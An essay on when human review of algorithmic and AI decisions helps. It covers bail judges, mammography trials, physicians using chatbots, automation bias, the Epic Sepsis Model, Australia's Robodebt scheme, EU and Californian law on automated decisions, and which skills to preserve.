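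A careful second opinion doesn't necessarily improve on the machine's decision. Suppose a hospital clinician reviews the decisions of a tool that is right 92% of the time. Working alone, she would be right 85% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's. The tool is right and she is wrong in 13.8% of cases (0.92 × 0.15), while she is right and the tool is wrong in 6.8% (0.08 × 0.85). So when they disagree, the tool is right about twice as often as she is. Overriding it every time they disagree would lower accuracy to her own 85%, while never overriding it would leave accuracy at 92%, the same as without her review. To improve on the tool, she has to recognise the disagreements in which she is right, such as those where she knows a relevant fact that the tool doesn't take into account.

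When one kind of error is much worse than the other, overruling the machine can do good overall even if most of the reversals are wrong. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as calling a healthy woman back for more tests. A radiologist is then right to call back a woman whom the program has cleared if the chance that the woman has cancer is more than 1 in 21. However, the hospital could get some of the same benefit without the radiologist by setting the program to flag more scans.

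Many bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to ignore it, so their decisions can test whether human judgement improves on the machine's. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in the courts it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The paper also found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic events.

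This is the clearest evidence that some cases turn on a decisive fact the machine doesn't have, and that most people are bad at spotting those cases. In principle, a court could let only the best judges override the machine, but it would first have to measure every judge's performance, and judges who are proud of their instincts may dislike the results.

Judges also follow recommendations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks this is because judges would be blamed less if a defendant they released on the algorithm's recommendation committed a violent crime.

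### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

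People who are better than the tool can usually tell which of its suggestions to take, while people who are worse than it will often overrule it when it is right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so their results might not have applied to systems that write and converse. The same three researchers have since automated their analysis, using AI agents to search for new studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 70th percentile. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

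The second figure is less reliable than the first. It rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself, and those who did may have chosen tasks at which they expected it to be good. Comparing the combination to whichever performer did better alone also sets the standard a little too high when an experiment is small, because that performer may have come out ahead by luck. This could account for some of the shortfall, though probably not all of it. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers who used them checked only 30 at each stage.

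The analysis also suggests that people add something when they and the AI handle different parts of a task, since these combinations did better on both measures. This is only a correlation between studies, but it fits Meehl's idea of having the nurse make the observations and using the equation to combine them. A reviewer who repeats a better tool's work can add little except errors, but this problem doesn't arise when the person does a part of the work that the tool can't do.

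### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from medicine comes from the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which divided the work of reading mammograms between radiologists and an AI program. In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The program also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

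Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is about 74 more cancers. The radiologists using AI also did 44% less reading, without raising more false alarms.

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes it as reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious, noting that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It did measure interval cancers, those found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

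The drop of 0.21 is much smaller than the 1.4 extra cancers that the radiologists found. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the drop would be only about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but it would take a longer study to find out.

MASAI is excellent evidence that radiologists using AI do better than two radiologists without it, but it can't show whether a radiologist improves on the AI's decisions, because a person read every scan in both groups. The program alone might have done worse than the combination, or nearly as well. A hospital that cites the trial as proof of the value of human oversight is claiming more than the trial tested.

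Some evidence suggests that radiologists and the program each catch cancers the other misses. When researchers ran a newer version of the program on old Norwegian scans, it gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and lower scores to the rest. It also gave its highest score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists hadn't caught. This is promising, although a high score is only a reason to look harder at a scan, not a diagnosis.

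### Physicians with a chatbot

A radiologist can inspect a spot marked by a screening program in a few seconds, but checking a chatbot's opinion about a complicated patient takes much longer. In a trial published in 2024, 50 American physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Expert graders, who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4, scored their reasoning.

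Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 were also slightly quicker, at 519 seconds a case against 565, but that could be chance too. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so a physician who submitted its answers unchanged would probably have outscored most of her colleagues.

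Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. The researchers suggested that the physicians might have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but didn't test either idea. Sánchez thinks the difficulty may lie in checking the machine's diagnosis. That takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided, so a physician can't easily tell when to defer to the machine.

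The test also suited the machine because someone had already talked to the patient, done the examination and decided which facts were worth writing down. In a real clinic the physician does all of this, and a model that scores 92% on her notes may do much worse if the notes leave something out.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap between models and physicians has probably widened since. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, also no longer new, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, choosing tests and managing cases. That is evidence about the model alone, and the evidence about physicians who use one is more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study with acted consultations, cites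 a later GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians have been trained in AI. Its own results included a sign of over-reliance.

A more accurate model makes it harder, in one respect, for a physician to decide when to overrule it. If the model is right 70% of the time, a good physician makes few extra mistakes by following her own judgement. If it is right 95% of the time, she is wrong in most of the cases where she disagrees with it, but the cases where she is right matter just as much to the patient.

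### When reviewers follow a wrong machine

Reviewers can fail by overriding too little as well as too much, because automation bias leads them to accept the machine's mistakes. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

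| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably account for some of this gap because they helped the radiologists. But even very experienced radiologists, whom a hospital would rely on to catch the machine's errors, got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

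The experiment had no real patients, and an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually bad. It's unclear whether this high error rate led the experiment to overstate or understate how often AI misleads readers. Readers who see an error every few scans ought to become suspicious, so a more reliable system might mislead them on a larger share of its mistakes, though it would make far fewer.

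People may also defer to human advisers in much the same way. In another experiment, the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so "automation bias" may just be ordinary deference. But a program's error can spread further than a senior colleague's, affecting every hospital that buys the program rather than a single ward.

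Training is the usual remedy, but one trial gives reason to doubt that it is enough. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six cases with access to a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though they didn't have to consult the model. The trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it clearly didn't remove it.

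Results outside the laboratory are less bleak. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases, cites a study of computers that read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians therefore rejected about three-quarters of the errors. They could look at the trace themselves, and had presumably learned to read one before they came to rely on the computer.

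*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. An attempt to identify the notes written with the chatbot's help did little better than guessing, which is useful evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot usually wrote what the physician would have written anyway, her notes would look the same whether or not she had thought about the case, and only the cases the chatbot got wrong could show whether she had.

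Automation bias depends on the reviewer seeing the machine's answer before she has formed her own. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD avoided this by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. But because both radiologists still read every scan, this method gives up most of the labour saving that many hospitals want the program for.

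### A tool that nobody had checked

All of this assumes that someone knows how accurate the tool is. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the mammography program in the Norwegian study scored 0.928.

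The program caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The program would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms.

Thousands of doctors and nurses could work with such a program without its weakness becoming known, because each of them saw one alert at a time. A nurse who gets seven false alarms for every real one may decide that the program is annoying, and she may well be right to ignore it. But she can't tell from this that it misses two-thirds of cases, because it gives no sign when it misses one. Bainbridge's plant operators, who had to judge whether an automatic controller was working properly, at least had a single plant to watch.

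Having a person review each decision is therefore the wrong check for this kind of failure. Hospitals needed someone to collect the outcomes of thousands of patients and compare them with the scores, the same exercise Burgess carried out on the psychiatrists. A hospital could do this before it starts using a program, and repeat it as its patients change.

That kind of audit still depends on clinicians. Scoring the program requires establishing which patients had sepsis, which depends partly on the tests clinicians ordered and what they wrote down. If clinicians come to look for sepsis only when the program raises the alarm, some of the cases it misses will never be recorded, which will make the program look more accurate.

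## Reasons for keeping a human decision-maker that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a welfare office audits its program for deciding claims and finds that it is more accurate than the officials, who can't tell which of its decisions to overrule. If only accuracy mattered, the office should let the program decide. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought that people should make some decisions even when a computer would be more accurate. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they can be made to do them.

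John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum called the question obscene, for two reasons. First, he argued that a computer hasn't lived a human life, so whatever intelligence it has is alien to human concerns. Second, he thought it wrong to put a machine in a person's place where the work calls for respect, understanding or love. The first reason depends on ability more than he wanted it to. He concluded that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom, which leaves open whether they could be given such tasks later. The second reason doesn't depend on what computers can do, but he asserts it more than he argues for it.

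In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning is what computers do, which is calculation, however powerful. Judgment requires a commitment to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in it. A program that turns a scan into a risk score is reckoning, and it has nothing at stake if the score is wrong. A radiologist knows that the scan is of a patient, and she will doubt her reading if it doesn't fit what she knows about him. Smith thought that no AI method proposed by then would produce judgment. He also worried that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more from each other, which is close to the Dreyfuses' warning.

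The management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum apply this to firms in an article for MIT Sloan Management Review. They fear that managers will stop asking what is right and ask only which result of a calculation is correct. For example, a program might rank staff by output to help a manager decide whom to lay off. Even if the ranking is accurate, she still has to ask whether it is right to dismiss a man whose output fell because he spent the year training newcomers.

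If a machine always made the same decisions as a caring and responsible person would, it is not obvious what anyone would lose by using it. The four arguments below are possible answers.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

When an official wrongly stops a family's payments, the family can complain about her, her manager can discipline her, and she may feel guilty. None of this applies to a program, so when a program makes the decision, nobody seems to be accountable for it.

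Someone can still be held responsible when a machine replaces a person. When building owners replaced lift operators with buttons, responsibility for accidents passed to the owners and manufacturers. A legislature can likewise make a welfare office liable for its program's decisions. This may be an improvement, because the office can pay compensation that no official could afford, and it can have the program changed.

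This reply is mostly right, but it works only if someone settles in advance who will answer for the decision. Otherwise the supplier who wrote the program, the manager who bought it and the minister who approved it can each blame the others. Braun (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites marketing research which suggests that people who let someone else choose for them feel less responsible when the choice turns out badly. He wants institutions to ask when and why they should delegate a decision at all, as well as how to improve the machine.

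Keeping a person in the process can make the problem worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some of the blame, but the research on vigilance that Bainbridge cited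 suggests that Uber had given her a job hardly anyone can do for hours at a time.

Some doctors fear the same treatment. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, quotes Dr Sandra Johnson, who wanted legal protection for doctors who use machines they don't fully understand. If a hospital keeps a doctor in the process so that someone is responsible for its program, it must also give her enough time and authority to make that responsibility fair. Otherwise it would be more honest for the hospital to take responsibility itself.

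### The person affected is owed reasons

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents. A woman who knows why the welfare office refused her claim can correct a mistaken fact, change what she does, or argue that the rule is unjust, but she can't do any of this if she knows only that a program gave her a low score.

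Their objection covers only programs whose predictions nobody can independently check when they are made. It doesn't cover a program that matches a face to a photograph, because an official can look at both. They also predict that as the state bases more of its decisions on such programs, people will gradually understand less of how it treats them. They call this "re-enchantment", after the sociologist Max Weber's idea that science and bureaucracy had "disenchanted" the world by making it explainable. This prediction would take decades to test.

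A score that predicts whether a claimant will commit fraud differs from the other instruments that officials use but can't explain. A food inspector who fines a restaurant because its fridge is too warm has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but not how it works. The rule she enforces is about temperature, and the owner can check her reading with his own thermometer. The fraud score doesn't measure anything the claimant has done, and the claimant has no other instrument to check it with.

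Human officials often give poor reasons too. The ballistics witness explained his conclusion in terms he hadn't used to reach it, and an official who dislikes a claimant can easily find a respectable reason to reject her claim. Someone who demands that a program reveal what actually produced its output is asking for more than people usually provide.

A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the real one. Suppose an official refuses a disability claim because the claimant can walk 200 metres. The claimant can bring a doctor's letter showing that she can't, and the next claimant who can't walk that far can cite the same reason and ask for the same treatment. They can use the reason this way because the office is bound by it. An office could also bind itself to reasons written by a language model, and would then have to reverse a refusal whenever the claimant disproved the stated reason.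 This argument supports a duty to give reasons and stand by them, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the decision.

Insisting on a human decision-maker can also hurt the people it is supposed to respect. If the program wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 claimants and the officials would wrongly refuse 70, keeping the officials denies 30 more claimants money they are entitled to. Most of them would presumably prefer the money to a conversation with an official. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that other considerations, especially better predictions, can outweigh the lack of reasons.

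An office can avoid much of this conflict by letting the program decide first and having officials hear appeals. If appeals correct half of the wrongful refusals, 20 families lose out when the program decides first and 35 when the officials do. Claimants can still put their case to a person. But appeals help only people who know something has gone wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. The official who hears the appeal must also be willing to disagree with the program.

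### Standards must stay open to revision

In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the formula lacked a fact. A formula can also have all the facts but be designed for the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital gives donated kidneys to the patients who will gain the most years of life, and its program predicts those years perfectly. A woman who gave one of her kidneys to her brother ten years ago now needs one herself, and she ranks below a slightly younger man. Her doctor may think past donors deserve some priority. A more accurate program wouldn't settle the matter, because the doctor isn't disputing the prediction.

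Accuracy can't replace the part of judgement that involves choosing a standard, because accuracy can only be measured against a standard. When researchers report that a program is right 92% of the time, they have already decided what counts as right.

But instead of leaving the doctor to make an exception, the people who set the rules can give past donors priority, as the American transplant system has done, and a computer can then apply the new rule to everyone. This is fairer, because a donor's chances would otherwise depend on which doctor she got. The power to depart from a standard also lets officials favour people they like. The study of bail judges who could override an algorithm gives little reason to trust most people with that power, at least where everybody accepts the goal.

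Someone still has to notice that the standard is wrong, and people usually notice this in a particular case. If nobody with authority looks at individual patients, the hospital may never learn that past donors are doing badly. A sensible compromise would let the doctor depart from the ranking if she writes down why, and have a committee review those reasons every few months. The committee could turn good reasons into rules and disallow bad ones.

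A language model that reads the whole file may well also point out that the patient is a past donor and that many people would want to give her priority. Smith would reply that the model doesn't care what happens to her, but it might still raise the point more reliably than a tired doctor. The model lacks the authority, however, to settle how much a past donor deserves. That depends on what people in a society owe each other, and they have a claim to decide it themselves even if a machine would produce better arguments. This version of Weizenbaum's claim seems stronger than his own, because it doesn't depend on what computers can understand. But it applies only to setting the standards, and most of the individual decisions that follow from them could still be delegated.

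### One error repeated everywhere

Suppose five banks each have their own loan officers, who wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the banks all switch to the same program, which wrongly refuses only 5%, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but they all refuse the same people, so 1 in 20 creditworthy applicants can't get a loan from any of them.

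Banks can also lose out by all using the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg, who worked on the bail study, and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own method. Deakin Law School similarly told the Australian inquiry that rights violations that might have affected a few people become systemic when an algorithm applies them to everyone in a similar position.

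Anton van den Hengel, a professor of computer science, told the same inquiry that bias is easier to find in a machine than in a person, because "you can ask a machine how biased it is". He has a point, since the banks' supplier could run the program on 10,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which nobody could do with a loan officer. The supplier could then correct any bias it found at every bank overnight. Another group of researchers answered that attempts to control bias in a system's output hadn't yet proved effective. Even if they had, somebody would need to run the test and want to act on the result.

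People's errors aren't fully independent either. Loan officers who learned from the same manual, or who share a prejudice, will refuse the same applicants. The argument therefore supports using several different decision-makers, and five different programs might meet that need better than five similar people. Adding a human reviewer at each bank helps only if the reviewers' mistakes differ from the program's, and automation bias tends to make them the same.

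### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government automating decisions about people, because a royal commission spent almost a year investigating it. It shows how answerability, reasons and appeals can all fail at once. But the system was much less accurate than the officials it replaced, so it can't show what would be wrong with a more accurate one.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, also received tax office figures on what employers had paid each person over a longer period, often a year. Its automated Robodebt system divided this income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half.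 Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. She would correctly report no earnings while on benefits, but the system would calculate that she had failed to declare A$500 in each of those fortnights.

The department had long compared its records with the tax office's. Before Robodebt, it used the differences to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced at length in *07 July 2023*, a law blog post also titled *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A compliance officer then checked the file, talked to the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to go online and disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. If the person didn't respond, the system averaged their income,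 raised a debt and often added a 10% penalty. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

The department had plenty of warning. In its own 2014 analysis, it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to Cabinet in March 2015 included a promise not to change how the government assessed income. In a pilot that year, about 60% of people didn't respond to the department's attempts to contact them, so it could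 expect to average the incomes of many people who had never seen a letter.

The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Newspapers reported demonstrably false debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials withheld legal advice from him and then gave him a misleading account of it. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law.

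People could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members set debts aside because an average can't prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The scheme ended only after two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

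### How much of Robodebt was the computer's doing

The worst mistake, averaging, was a policy that did not need a computer. From July 2015, more than a year before the online system was fully running, staff did averaging by hand on a much larger scale than before. The program did exactly the arithmetic that officials wanted. People also pushed for savings and misled Cabinet. Carney cites an article by Paul Henman which argues for this reason that Robodebt was not a failure of technology.

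With automation, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. Automation also removed the people who used to look at each file. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the online phase, so the system issued debts based on wrong data without any review. The commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms.

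The old process, in which officers actually investigated, would probably have prevented the disaster, but a person checking each debt could do little good while the policy required them to treat an average as proof. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem while the programme was still manual. She raised it with her supervisors and later wrote to the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns. In early 2017 the minister responsible put a manual step back in before the system averaged anyone's income, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

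Robodebt also involved many people who could have answered for it. The royal commission referred six of them to the anti-corruption authorities. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the other department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. These findings came 11 years after the Cabinet decision, which weakens the claim that human decision-makers can be held to account, though nobody would have reached even these findings without the officials' emails.

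The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a law giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review and a plain explanation of the process, and allowing outside experts to examine the rules. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems, but didn't recommend that a person make every decision. Carney thinks that later reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct their own cases, but have done little about harm to whole groups. That gap is serious because the tribunal had been correcting individual cases all along.

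### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

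An organisation could try to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on the score when they decide whether to lend, even if an employee gives the final approval.

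Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding claims for public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by its safety rules.

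On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. As with Article 22, much will depend on how much a manager must do for a court to find that the AI didn't act alone. If a program produces a list of 50 people to dismiss and a manager approves it in ten minutes, a human has taken part, but it's hard to see how that helps the people on the list.

The clearest official position concerns nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, both governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statements aren't a treaty and include no way to check compliance, but few people would defend the opposite view. It hardly makes sense here to suppose that the machine is more accurate, because there is no record of past nuclear attacks against which to measure its error rate. Nor could the machine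 decide first and people hear appeals afterwards, though that may be a good way to handle welfare claims.

### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that they rely on people to recognize when an algorithm is wrong. Most experiments find that people can't do this reliably, and neither could the bail judges or the radiologists. A law can require overseers to be aware of automation bias, but that awareness doesn't enable them to spot errors.

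Green also thinks these rules do harm. An agency can adopt a program it would otherwise have trouble defending, and reassure critics that a person has the final say. When the program fails, the agency can blame that person, who becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone. The manual step in Robodebt fits Green's account fairly well. The royal commission accepted that the minister partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of its basic features.

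His objection is strongest against rules that have a person review one decision after another. An overseer who can stop the whole system only has to notice that complaints are piling up or that tribunals keep reversing the same kind of decision. She doesn't need to decide individual cases better than the program does. Robodebt produced evidence of this sort within months, but the scheme lacked an overseer who had the power to act on it and no stake in the savings.

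Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects of them. The public would also have a chance to reject the plan before the algorithm was used. For example, if a hospital planted errors in its radiologists' drafts and the radiologists missed most of them, the hospital would have to train them better, give them more time, or stop counting their signatures as a safeguard.

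## Ways of preserving skill, and which skills to let go

A hospital whose radiologists miss most of the errors planted in their drafts could pay to rebuild their skill. But people have lost many skills without regretting it. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, the physician Robert Wachter says he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine". The Digital Skills & Jobs Platform notes that each generation of programming languages took programmers further from the instructions a machine runs, and few programmers want to go back.

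Tanner reports an example from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, which is done through small cuts, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved, and surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening the patient up.

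This is a good objection to the idea that every lost skill is a loss, but it applies only to "many" complications, not all. Chehade gives no figures for how often surgeons still have to open the abdomen or how many patients were harmed before the new techniques were available. People also tend to remember the skills that turned out not to matter. When keyhole surgery was new, nobody could have known which complications later techniques would solve, so a hospital that stopped teaching open surgery then would have been taking a risk with its patients' safety.

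### A test for which skills to keep

Chehade's example suggests when a skill is worth its upkeep. The machine must be able to fail, the failure must be costly, a practised person must then be able to do better than an unpractised one, and she must have time to step in. As a rough formula, the value of keeping the skill for a year is

n × p × q × L,

where n is how often people use the machine in a year, p the chance that it fails each time, q how much practice raises the chance that someone puts things right in time, and L the harm this prevents. Because these are multiplied, the skill has little value as a fallback if any of them is close to zero.

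Suppose a hospital does 500 keyhole operations a year, 1% of them go wrong in a way that only open surgery can fix, and a surgeon who is practised in open surgery raises the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The skill then saves one life a year (500 × 0.01 × 0.2). If better techniques reduce the failure rate to 0.1%, it saves one life every ten years. The hospital might then do better to keep a few surgeons in practice than to train all of them.

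A machine may also be unavailable. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) points out that not every health-care system can afford surgical robots costing millions of dollars. A surgeon who has trained only on a robot may later work at a hospital without one.

People can let most mental arithmetic go, but they should keep the ability to estimate. Calculators hardly ever break, and almost everyone carries a spare in their phone, so adults have little reason to practise long division. But people mistype. Suppose a nurse has to give a 20 kg child a drug at 0.15 mg per kilogram, which makes 3 mg. If she types 1.5 instead of 0.15, the calculator shows 30. She has time to notice the mistake, but only if she knows roughly how big the answer should be.

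Whether to preserve skill in polyp detection is harder to decide. The program can break down or miss a growth, and some growths that a doctor misses turn into cancer. But if the program is down for a day, the hospital can postpone most colonoscopies, so it doesn't need every endoscopist to stay highly skilled at working without it. The skill may matter more while the program is running, because the endoscopist is already watching the screen and can catch a growth that the program missed.

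Flying an aircraft by hand is clearly a skill worth preserving. An autopilot can fail or disconnect, and everyone on board may die if the pilots can't take over. Once in the air, they can't postpone the flight or take an afternoon to relearn what they have forgotten.

Relearning is an alternative where there is more time. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners a year after they had learned to stitch under a microscope. They had slowed down, but after one more attempt they were about as fast as at the end of their training. The quality of their stitching also improved, but it didn't fully recover. A firm that would have a week's warning before it needed a skill could let people get rusty and then retrain them, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient needs the skill immediately.

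The test also covers only a skill's value as a fallback. A pupil who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a reliable calculator. So a school may be right to teach a skill that adults can safely forget.

### Flying by hand

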